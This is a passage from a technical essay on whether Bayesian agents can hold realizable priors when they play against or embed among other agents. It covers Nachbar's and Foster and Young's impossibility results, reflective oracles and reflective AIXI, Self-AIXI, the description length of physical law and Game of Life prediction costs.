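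The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both players to flip fair coins. Each can then know the other's strategy exactly, even though neither can predict the next flip. But a player who cares only about the current round has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails are equally good for him. If the matcher thinks that the mismatcher will show heads with probability 0.51, his best response is to show heads every time.

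Nachbar works through a version with three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip every round. Suppose each player's prior gives each strategy a weight of one third. None of the three is a best response to this prior, because a good response has to use what the player learns. One best response for the matcher is to show heads in round 1 and then, in every later round, whatever the mismatcher showed in round 1. The corresponding response for the mismatcher is to show heads in round 1 and then, in every later round, the opposite of the matcher's first move.

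| Round | Matcher's forecast of heads | Matcher shows | Mismatcher's forecast of heads | Mismatcher shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Heads | 0.50 | Heads |
| 2 | 0.83 | Heads | 0.83 | Tails |
| 3 | 0.50 | Heads | 0.90 | Tails |
| 4 | 0.50 | Heads | 0.94 | Tails |

From round 2 onwards, the matcher loses every time. Having seen both heads and tails, he is certain that the mismatcher is flipping a coin, because this is the only hypothesis the data have not ruled out. Against a coin, heads is as good as tails, so he has no reason to change.

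Players with this prior can fail to match even when both want to. If one opens with heads and the other with tails, each then switches to the other's opening move, and they fail to match again. Both conclude that the other is flipping a coin, and they may go on failing to match forever.

### Learnable, varied and optimal

Adding the best responses to the three-strategy class may not repair it, because a prior over the larger class has best responses of its own, which may again be outside the class. Nachbar (1997), the published version of the same paper, shows that in many repeated games, players who optimise under sufficiently varied priors each choose a strategy "that his opponent was certain would not be played".

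Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in its final form in 2005, generalises the result. It considers a set of strategies for each player, which represents what the opponent thinks possible, and three conditions on these sets:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from their sets, each learns to predict the other's moves in nearly all rounds.
- **Variety.** If a player's set contains a strategy, the opponent's set contains one that does the same calculation and translates the resulting moves by any fixed rule. A set that contains a randomising strategy also contains a non-random one that always picks moves the randomising strategy makes reasonably likely.
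- **Consistency.** Each player's set contains strategies that are as close as one likes to a best response to that player's prior.

No priors satisfy all three conditions in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors or many coordination games, however much the players care about the future. If the players care little enough about the future, the result extends to every game in which neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the alternatives. It does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is such a move.

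The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any non-random strategy the matcher might use, the evil twin is a strategy for the mismatcher that always shows the opposite of what the matcher will show, so the matcher loses every round. If the matcher learned to predict this, he would foresee losing forever, although he could break even on average by flipping a coin. His strategy would no longer be a best response to his updated beliefs, so it could not have been a best response to his prior.

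Variety ensures that the evil twin is in the mismatcher's set, and learnability ensures that the matcher would learn to predict it. Therefore no non-random strategy in the matcher's set is a best response. Randomising does not help, because if a randomising strategy is a best response, so is any non-random strategy that always picks one of its possible moves. Variety puts at least one of these non-random strategies in the matcher's set, and we have already shown that no such strategy there is a best response.

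The evil twin defeats the matcher in the same way that Putnam's bad sequence defeats a predictor, and the mismatcher has a motive to use it because playing it wins every round.

Sets defined by a limit on complexity usually meet the variety condition. Examples are the set of all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds and the set of all strategies that a computer program can carry out. Raising the limit adds strategies to the set, but it also makes the best responses more complicated. Nachbar compares this to Dawid's observation that a Bayesian's forecasting rule tends to be more complicated than any of the processes the Bayesian thinks possible.

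Prediction can still work in practice despite the theorem. In a model called fictitious play, each player treats the other as a coin with an unknown, fixed bias. This assumption is false, since both players react to the past. In matching pennies, the share of heads and the players' forecasts nevertheless approach one half. These are the frequencies of a Nash equilibrium, although neither player is randomising. In some games with more than two moves, however, play follows cycles that an observer would easily notice but the players never detect.

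Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strong because players only need to be able to learn the optimal strategies in the set. Norman shows that, under this weaker condition, learning and optimising are compatible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. The priors that make this possible still have to suit the strategies that optimal players will use.

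### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young proved an impossibility result without restricting the players' priors or learning methods. They start with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and every Nash equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. Matching pennies is an example. Before the first round, each payoff changes by a small random amount. Each player sees only their own new payoffs, but both know the distribution of the changes. The players then play this same game forever.

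The theorem assumes that both players are perfectly rational, care less about later payoffs than earlier ones, and learn about each other only from observed moves. If the random changes are small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared difference between that player's forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities does not shrink to zero. The players also do not approach a Nash equilibrium.

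The mechanism is easiest to see when the players care only about the current round, a case James Jordan studied earlier. Two confident predictions cannot both be right, so at least one player has to randomise. A rational player does this only if both moves have the same expected payoff. Suppose the matcher gets 1.02 points for a match on heads, 0.99 for a match on tails, and nothing for a mismatch. He is indifferent only if he expects the other player to choose heads with a probability of exactly 0.99/2.01, or about 0.4925.

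A player's forecast depends on his prior and the moves so far. There are only countably many possible histories, so he can make only countably many different forecasts. If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability is zero that any of these forecasts is exactly the one that would make him indifferent between his actions. So with probability one, both players strictly prefer one action in every round, and at least one of their forecasts is substantially wrong.

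Players who care about the future could follow predictable patterns with rewards and punishments, so Foster and Young need a longer argument. Suppose both players predict accurately over a long run of rounds. Each can roughly break even by flipping a coin, and their payoffs add up to roughly zero, so neither can expect to gain much. But if either player's next move were predictable, the other could profit. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the run, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero.

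Together with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this means that at least one player's prior almost certainly lacks a grain of truth. If both priors had one, the players would have learned to predict each other.

The result depends on players optimising perfectly. If each player expects the other to flip a fair coin, and is willing to flip one when the two sides are almost equally good, both can flip coins and predict each other correctly. Their loss is no larger than the small changes in the payoffs. Nachbar's later theorem also covers players who only approximately optimise.

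Whether a prediction is correct also depends on what it is compared with. The mismatcher's private payoffs may make her certain to show heads, while the matcher can only say that half of the opponents who might have played this way so far would show heads. Foster and Young count his forecast of 0.5 as an error because they compare it with what this particular opponent will do, but it can be exactly right as a forecast about all the opponents he might be facing.

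### AIXI against AIXI

For an AIXI agent in a two-player game, the environment consists of the game and the other player. AIXI's hypothesis class therefore includes any opponent whose moves a program can generate. No program can generate AIXI's own choices, so in general the class does not include another AIXI agent, and two AIXI agents playing each other each assign probability zero to the other being AIXI. Nachbar makes a similar remark about fictitious play, where it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

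In some games the omission makes no difference. Suppose two agents plan as AIXI does, but already know they are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Both will always defect, and "the other player always defects" is a simple computable hypothesis. The second agent falls outside the first agent's hypothesis class only if the game makes the second agent's moves uncomputable.

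The same problem affects agents with limited computing time. A Bayesian mixture takes far more steps to run than any program in it, so its hypothesis class may not contain an agent like itself. Allowing each program as many steps as the whole mixture takes doesn't help, because the mixture would then take even more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that reflective oracles allow the class to be widened to include other AIXI agents.

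### Omega and Bob

An agent may also face an opponent with much more computing power. The standard example in decision theory is Omega, an extremely good predictor. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb argues that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega. A perfect model of Omega would include Omega's perfect model of Bob, so Bob would have a perfect model of himself, which Gelb rules out by irreflexivity.

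This argument assumes that a perfect model of Omega must reproduce everything inside Omega, but a Bayesian only needs to predict what Omega will do. Suppose Bob is the matcher in matching pennies and has 1,000 steps of computation per move, while Omega has 10,000. Omega runs Bob's program, sees what he is about to show, and shows the opposite. Like the agent facing the box, Bob can learn the short rule "Omega shows the opposite of what I show", although knowing the rule does not help him win.

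Gelb also assumes that Bob cannot have a perfect model of himself. He could store one, as quines show, but he could not generally run it in time to use the result. The argument therefore works only if "model" means a simulation that finishes before Bob has to act.

Even then, the regress does not arise for every pair of agents. If Bob and Omega both flip fair coins in matching pennies, each can know the other's strategy exactly, as well as its own, because neither strategy involves any calculation about the other player.

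The argument is much stronger when Omega's moves depend on a long calculation with no shortcut. Bob cannot finish that calculation in time, but Omega can still run Bob's program. Omega's hypothesis class can then contain Bob, while Bob's does not contain Omega.

Making one player more powerful does not remove the conflict Nachbar found. In one of his examples, one player's set contains the strategies that a machine with finite memory can carry out, and the other's contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out. These sets are still inconsistent under any priors that make them learnable. The player with finite memory can consider stronger opponents possible, but then no strategy in that player's own set is a best response.

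### When realizability is inconsistent

Demski and Garrabrant argue that in games, realizability can be inconsistent, meaning that no agents could satisfy it, however powerful they were. This is a stronger claim than calling it unrealistic, which would mean only that real agents have too little memory or computing time to satisfy it.

Ken Binmore gave a simple example in 1987, which Nachbar describes. Two players play matching pennies, and each is a procedure that reads a full description of the opponent's procedure and then chooses heads or tails. No procedure can choose the best response to every opponent, even with unlimited computing time. If one could, both players could use it and both would win, but every round has a loser.

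Two players can both have realizable priors without contradiction. The grim trigger players do, and so do two players who expect each other to flip fair coins. The contradiction comes from further conditions, such as confident predictions by both players or the variety that Nachbar requires.

Nachbar also discusses David Canning's 1992 result that restricting the procedures players may use can make optimal choices possible again in many games. But where a game has several equilibria, each restriction amounts to a rule for choosing among them. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If one driver's prior allows only for people who keep left and the other's only for people who keep right, each can act rationally and they will still collide. For both priors to contain the truth, something has to coordinate them before the drivers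 meet.

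## Do reflective oracles give embedded agents a realizable prior?

Two agents can coordinate their priors by consulting the same source. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described such a source, an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used it to construct a hypothesis class that contains every computable environment, as well as environments where other ideal Bayesian agents use the same class. An agent with access to this oracle can therefore have a realizable prior over a world that contains agents like itself, but no computer can fully provide the oracle.

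### How the oracle answers

Consider programs that output 0 or 1 and can flip coins and query the oracle. A query names a program, an input and a number p. It asks, roughly, whether the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability above p. In the definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, each program and input has a number q that fixes the oracle's answers:

- If p is below q, the answer is yes.
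- If p is above q, the answer is no.
- If p equals q, the oracle may answer at random.

For a program that always finishes, q is the probability that it outputs 1. For a program that may run forever, the output probabilities only limit q to a range. If the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

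An agent can find q to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range. It tries p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and after ten queries it knows q to within a thousandth. It never has to run the program, so two agents can predict each other without simulating each other in an endless loop.

The random answers prevent contradictions. A program can obtain its own text by the method behind quines and query the oracle about itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano considered a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The table shows the result for different answers.

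| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always no |
| 70% | 30% | Always no |
| 50% | 50% | Yes or no, at random |
| 0% | 100% | Always yes |

The oracle can be consistent only if it answers by flipping a fair coin. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time, so that the program output 1 with a probability of exactly 0.3.

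### Why a consistent oracle exists

The oracle has to avoid contradictions for infinitely many programs, many of which query it about one another. The existence proof uses two infinite lists. One gives the probability of a yes for every query, and the other gives the probability of each output for every program. The query probabilities determine what the programs will output, and the output probabilities determine which answers the rule allows. A reflective oracle exists if some pair of lists satisfies both requirements. Such a pair is a fixed point, like an election forecast that is still correct after voters have read it and reacted.

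The argument about elections required turnout never to jump. Here the required answer jumps from no to yes as q rises past p, but when q equals p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. On a graph, this adds a vertical line that joins the two levels and closes the gap another curve could pass through. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952, then guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it.

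There can be many fixed points. Suppose a program asks the same question about itself but outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. The oracle can then always answer yes, always answer no, or flip a fair coin, and each choice is consistent.

### A class that contains its own best agents

The hypothesis class contains every probability rule that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate. It includes ordinary computable environments, so the true environment does not have to use the oracle.

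A program can list all the hypotheses in this class, although no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. If a program might run forever, the probabilities of its outputs can sum to less than one. The reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to outputs, so every program on the list defines a full probability distribution.

The class also contains a mixture of its members, because a program can use the oracle to look up each member's prediction and then average the predictions. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to priors like Solomonoff's, whose weights a program can only approximate from below. Their mixture program needs the probability it assigned to the data so far, which it gets by querying the oracle about itself.

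To act on this mixture, an agent has to compare the expected rewards of its actions. It can calculate them to any accuracy, but if two actions are exactly equal, no amount of accuracy will show that they are. The agent could go on calculating forever. Wyeth and colleagues have it use the oracle instead. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with this probability:

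(1 + value of the first action − value of the second) / 2.

If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and takes the first action if the answer is yes. In a tie the answer may be random, but both actions are then equally good.

An agent that follows this procedure is a program with access to the oracle. The class therefore contains the best responses to priors over the class, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. The version of AIXI that uses this class is called reflective AIXI, and the class includes environments that contain multiple reflective AIXI agents.

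Putnam's argument does not defeat this mixture. A program can ask the oracle whether the mixture gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and then output the less likely symbol. But this program is in the class, so the mixture must learn to predict it. If the mixture favours one symbol even slightly, the program is certain to output the other, and the forecast is wrong by more than one half. With probability one, this can happen only finitely many times. From then on, the mixture must give both symbols a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answers must approach a fair coin, so the program's output does too.

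Such an exact tie would normally be very unlikely. The oracle can produce it because the mixture includes programs that never finish, and the oracle sets the probabilities of their outputs.

The class still leaves out some environments. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every environment in the class, but a diagonal argument can construct environments that are not limit-computable. Reflective oracles do allow the class to include the agent itself and others like it.

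### Learning to play against one another

In matching pennies, suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with a probability above 1/2. The matcher shows heads after a yes, and the mismatcher shows tails after a yes. If the mismatcher were more likely to show heads, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming the mismatcher is more likely to show tails leads to a similar contradiction. So both must show heads half the time. Each player is then making a best response to the other, although the randomness comes from the oracle and neither player has decided to flip a coin.

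These players know each other's programs. Wyeth and colleagues also prove a result for players who have to learn. Each player's prior is a mixture over the whole class of strategies, and the players repeatedly play a game with known, computable payoffs. With probability one, their play from some time on closely resembles that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. This supplies a proof missing from the 2016 paper, which suggested that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but whose proofs concerned a different kind of learner.

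This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class fails part of his variety condition, which requires every randomising strategy to have a non-random counterpart that makes only moves the randomising strategy is likely to make. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that has no such counterpart. In round t, it queries the oracle for the move of the tth program on the list and does the opposite. Every non-random strategy in the class is on the list. If it is fortieth, its move in round 40 is one that the contrary strategy would never make.

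The convergence theorem also does not contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because it does not cover the games they consider. Their theorem alters payoffs randomly, and since there are only countably many programs, with probability one no program in the class can compute the altered payoffs. Their argument also needs exact ties to be practically impossible, but the oracle can produce them.

Learning is harder when agents do not know what game they are in. An agent may have a realizable prior and still act badly because its beliefs deter it from experimenting. For example, an agent that believes leaving a room will kill it stays inside and never finds out that the door leads to a garden. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any environment and any set of non-random strategies, every agent can hold beliefs that make its own strategy look optimal and that its observations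 never contradict.

The 2016 solution avoids this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as though that environment were the true one, then draws again. This makes it try actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. If all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response approaches one. The players do not need to know the rules or even that other players exist.

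This guarantee is less reassuring if mistakes can be permanent. Random exploration may disable the agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that every strategy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI plans its future actions, but an embedded agent could also predict them, as it predicts everything else in its world. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture over environments and another over the strategies it might be following. It estimates the reward from taking each available action and then behaving as it predicts it will, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

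At first, this amounts to planning one step ahead. But the agent's model of itself learns from its past choices, which all came from such comparisons. Once it expects to make the same comparison at the next step, it in effect plans two steps ahead, and later three. Catt and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. One assumption was that the class of strategies the agent considers includes its own, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues showed that reflective oracles provide one, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows this too.

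However, Catt and colleagues also assumed that unusual actions would not leave the agent much further from optimal behaviour than its usual ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this assumption can fail. It constructs a computable environment and a universal machine for the Solomonoff prior with which Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally, even by the standard of its own beliefs. Planning any fixed number of steps ahead does not prevent this failure, but an agent that keeps extending its planning horizon as it learns avoids it.

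Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents with a single prior over "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions and observations together. With a reflective oracle, a universe that contains such agents belongs to their hypothesis class, so their predictions converge to the truth.

A single prior also lets an agent learn about others from its own behaviour. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A universe where it meets an unrelated opponent with a 1,000-bit program takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one where it meets its twin takes little more than 1,000. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives much more weight to the universe with the twin. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, such an agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that its twin will cooperate too.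 Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should choose its actions based on such evidence, and a realizable prior does not settle that dispute.

The same paper introduces a second kind of oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of one mixture. Programs that never finish add nothing to this mixture, whereas a reflective oracle may divide their probability arbitrarily. The drawback is that all agents must share the same prior, and a program may make only a limited number of queries before each output. Exact planning over an infinite future is then impossible, but agents whose plans become longer and more accurate over time still belong to their own hypothesis class.

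### Can the Solomonoff prior predict an agent's own actions?

A simpler approach is to drop the oracle and use the ordinary Solomonoff prior to predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with these predictions joint AIXI. Its choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. The history therefore comes from outside the class, and they analyse the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

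In their example, the agent outputs a bit and the environment sends the same bit back. A person would notice this within a few rounds. But a theorem that Hutter proved in 2011 with Tor Lattimore and Vaibhav Gavane implies that, for some sequence of actions, the prior's probability of the copied bit does not converge to one. For that sequence, the probability the prior gives to all the observations so far also shrinks to zero. AIXI's usual prior avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to the observations. "Copy the last action" is then a short program with a fixed positive weight.

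The error comes from the probability that the Solomonoff prior assigns to the sequence ending. Suppose the prior gives the copied bit a probability of 0.60 and the wrong bit 0.01, which leaves 0.39 for the sequence ending. Rescaling the two bits' probabilities to sum to one raises the copied bit's to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this rescaling at every step, the forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing observations, whatever the actions are. They do not know whether this extends to environments that involve chance, but think it unlikely.

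They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, since the proof has an adversary choose them. Reflective AIXI does not need a worst-case analysis, because its own actions come from within its hypothesis class.

| Agent | What its prior covers | Does its class contain the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | No |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and observations together | No |
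| Reflective AIXI | Environments that may use the oracle | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Environments and, separately, its own strategies | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Embedded AIXI | Universes that produce actions and observations together | Yes, with a reflective oracle |

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took a more radical approach in 2012, which they called space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme form, the agent is a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe, and the machine can read, run or overwrite them like any other bits. An outside designer judges which initial bits would lead to the best future, so the prior belongs to the designer and the agent does not need one. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

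### What the oracle costs

A reflective oracle answers a question about a program in one step, however long that program would take to run. The agents that use it also have unlimited memory and computing time. The construction therefore shows that agents can in principle predict each other without contradiction, but it does not help an agent use a hypothesis it has no time to run. Wyeth and Hutter call this lack of computational bounds the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI.

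The agents also have to share one oracle. Suppose two players want their coins to match, and each shows heads if the oracle answers that the other is likely to show heads. One reflective oracle makes both show heads every time, and another makes both show tails. If one player consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, their coins never match, even though each player is certain they will.

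In this game, players who can learn would soon notice each other's habit. In general they might not be able to, because for any probability rule, some reflective oracle lets a program generate it. A player with a different oracle may therefore behave in ways outside the first player's hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable when a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment, and suggest, more speculatively, that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

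Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible queries. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a probability of answering yes that is a multiple of 2^(−k), then runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check for contradictions. If it cannot extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Every answer eventually settles because each stage has only finitely many possibilities. However, stage ten already has about 10^30 possible sets of answers, though the program need not try them all. The program also can never determine whether an answer is final.

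This makes reflective AIXI limit-computable, which exact AIXI is not, and Wyeth and Hutter see it as a promising basis for approximations. But a bounded agent has to act before the answers settle. If it follows a computable rule for when to stop, it loses the guarantee, for the reason Sterkenburg gave for Solomonoff induction. Agents that stop at different stages may also rely on different answers, in which case they no longer share an oracle.

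*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that a neural network could play a similar role in practice. If its training data come from agents that predict one another, the network can output a prediction directly, without simulating any agent. An imperfect network could improve its predictions by reasoning explicitly through a few rounds of what each agent expects the others to expect. None of the convergence theorems apply to such a network, and how to train one to approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simple worlds is an open problem.

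## If the laws of physics are simple, is the world in the prior after all?

Reflective oracles enlarge the hypothesis class with a device that nobody can build, but the class may not need enlarging. Physicists describe nearly everything they observe with a few equations. If someone can turn those equations into a program, the ordinary Solomonoff prior already contains it. Emmy's world may be enormous, but it can still have a short description, and the prior weights worlds by the length of their descriptions.

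### The world in twenty kilobytes

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) estimated how long the description would be. He combined general relativity with the standard model of particle physics, which covers all known phenomena except gravity. The equations and their twenty or so measured constants take about a page, the definitions of the symbols another, and the underlying mathematics a third. Hutter guessed that a working program would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that.

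To predict what a particular person will see, the program must also pick out that person. Hutter numbers all the stars that have ever existed in order of their creation, so 75 bits identify the Sun. Three more bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 pick out one human from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, compared with 160,000 for the physics.

If K is the total number of bits, the Solomonoff prior gives the world a weight of about 2^(−K). That weight is tiny, but the learner's loss depends only on its logarithm. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that if the world is deterministic, the total log loss is at most K bits. With Hutter's figures, a learner could ever make at most about 160,000 mistakes. A camera recording a million bits per second produces that many bits in about a sixth of a second. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal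 Induction* also shows that after t symbols, the probability the prior gives to a wrong next symbol is below 1/t, except at a vanishing fraction of steps.

K depends on which universal machine runs the program. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, considers the choice unimportant because a compiler of fixed length can translate programs for one machine into programs for another. The bound therefore changes by at most the compiler's length, although that length could be very large for a perversely chosen machine.

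### Computable laws and quantum chance

Nobody has written Hutter's program. He concedes that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent and that it is not obvious how to turn them into a simulation. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) calls it an open question whether a program for the universe exists.

Schmidhuber assumes that time advances in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes the universe at each step. Established physics uses continuous quantities. If the mass of the electron is a real number whose digits continue forever without a pattern, no program contains the exact law, so the prior is misspecified by the strict definition.

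This would do little harm. Hutter notes that after n observations, a smooth theory typically needs each constant only to an accuracy of about 1/√n, which takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits. The loss therefore keeps growing, but very slowly. After a trillion observations, it is about 20 bits per constant, or 400 bits for twenty constants.

The laws might also be uncomputable in some worse way, but the prior's total log loss would still exceed that of Hutter's program by at most K bits, because this bound holds however the data arose. Demski and Garrabrant therefore warn against reading AIXI's prior as an assumption that the world is computable. The prior has a bound of this kind relative to every computable predictor, and a program for known physics is an exceptionally good one.

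Quantum mechanics appears to add a great deal of information. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, imagines a physicist, Angélica, who measures the spins of n silver atoms and writes 1 for up and 0 for down. If each result is a fair coin flip, describing her notebook takes about n bits.

However, the true environment can be a probability rule, and the rule "each spin is up half the time" is short. In that case, K is only the length of the rule. The expected squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most about K ln 2. Both the learner and someone who knows the rule lose one bit on each spin.

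Hutter illustrates the alternative with a string that begins 110010010000111111011010, which looks like coin flips but is π in binary. A program for π is longer than a program for a fair coin, but it predicts every digit, so it soon gets more weight. Schmidhuber suggests that quantum events may also be the output of a short program that physicists have not found. The Solomonoff prior would eventually learn that program if it exists, and would still predict well if it doesn't, because the prior also contains the rule that the events are random.

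### Does the starting state have to be simple?

The laws determine what happens only when combined with an initial state, which might take far more bits to describe than the laws. Tegmark argues that it need not, because the wave function, the mathematical object that describes a quantum system, may have been very simple just after the Big Bang. Gravity and other chaotic processes then amplified tiny quantum differences into different arrangements of stars and planets. If the wave function never collapses, all these arrangements exist in separate branches. Together they have a short description, even though any one branch looks very complicated to the people in it.

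Tegmark compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture produced by repeating the formula z² + c. He acknowledges that his argument fails if wave functions really collapse, since each spin measurement would then add one bit.

*Is the Universe Really So Simple?* asks whether physics is about the information in the whole wave function or only what appears in one branch. A predictor has to predict what appears in its own branch. Angélica's notebook still contains n unpredictable digits, even if the set of all possible notebooks has a very short description.

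But realizability does not require the initial state to have a short description. Cosmologists often treat the early variations in density as a random draw from a distribution, which a single function can describe. A program for that distribution can be short even if the draw itself would take an enormous amount of data to record. On average, the learner then loses at most about K bits more than a physicist who knows the laws and the distribution but not the draw. The same applies to the litre of air with an unknown bit for each molecule. The learner may make 10^22 more mistakes than somebody who knows every molecule, but hardly any more than somebody who knows only the statistics.

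### The cost of finding oneself

If program length were all that mattered, there would be much shorter theories of everything. Hutter's most extreme example is a program that writes out the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). Its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of any finite universe. But an observer can't use it to predict anything without knowing where in the output to look, and stating that position takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

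Schmidhuber's program for all computable universes has a milder version of this problem. It runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second remaining step, and so on, so it eventually computes every step of every computable universe. Schmidhuber points out that specifying this program takes far less information than specifying one that computes a single typical universe. Hutter replies that an observer still has to specify which universe to use for predictions, which takes as many bits as an ordinary theory of that universe.

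Hutter's 111 bits identify a person, but a program for physics also needs a rule that translates the particles and fields it generates into the signals an agent receives from a camera or a retina. This is called a bridge rule in the study of naturalised induction, which is about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Hutter includes the observer's powers of perception in his formal theory but not in his bit count.

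Vanessa Kosoy thinks this omission hides most of the complexity. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, she calls the translation from quantum fields to camera pixels "monstrous". She also describes what can go wrong when hypotheses are about the agent's own inputs. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, because the law would have to single out one camera from everything in the universe. But the AI's bridge rule has already singled out the camera, so for the AI the hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, which is much more than a physicist would give it.

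Kosoy's objection weakens the appeal to Occam's razor, since scientists judge the simplicity of the equations without a bridge rule, but it does not remove the world from the prior. Nobody has measured the length of a bridge rule. If it took ten million bits, the limit on mistakes would rise to about ten million, which is the number of bits that the camera recording a million bits per second produces in ten seconds. Kosoy and Alexander Appel have proposed a different kind of hypothesis, which describes the universe from outside. The agent then has to search that universe for places where its own program is running.

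### Eighteen bits of law, a million cells

So far, the objection holds up well for a learner with unlimited computing power. But an embedded agent also has to use the law it has written down, and John Conway's Game of Life shows how different writing down a law is from using it. Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid, where each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A cell has two possible states and nine possible counts of live neighbours, which makes 18 cases, so the complete law can be written in 18 bits, one for each case.

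Suppose an agent occupies 10,000 cells of a million-cell Game of Life grid. A 1,000-bit program lays out the starting pattern, and 20 bits specify which cell the agent is watching. The law, the starting pattern and the location take about 1,040 bits, and the agent can store nearly ten times that many. A Solomonoff inductor outside the grid would make roughly a thousand mistakes at most.

The agent inside the grid has to keep up with the world. In Life, no influence travels faster than one cell per tick, so the state of a cell after T ticks depends on a starting block 2T + 1 cells wide. The direct way to predict the cell is to update every cell in that block that could affect it. The table compares this work with the most the agent could do if each of its cells performed one useful update per tick. A real computer made of Life cells would be far slower.

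| Ticks since the start | Starting cells that matter | Updates needed to predict one cell | Most updates the agent could have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 441 | 1,330 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 10,201 | 166,650 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 40,401 | 1,333,300 | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 361,201 | 35,999,900 | 3,000,000 |

By tick 50, the block has more cells than the agent does, and after about 87 ticks the agent falls permanently behind. The agent could save memory by working backwards from the cell to its nine predecessors, then to the nine predecessors of each of those, and so on. But looking back just 20 ticks this way can take 9^20 steps, or about 10^19.

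The agent can sometimes predict a Life pattern with a shortcut instead of computing every tick. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so the agent can easily work out where a lone glider will be in a thousand ticks. Other Life patterns act as general-purpose computers, and for many of the calculations they can perform, nobody knows a shortcut.

### How much computing the universe does

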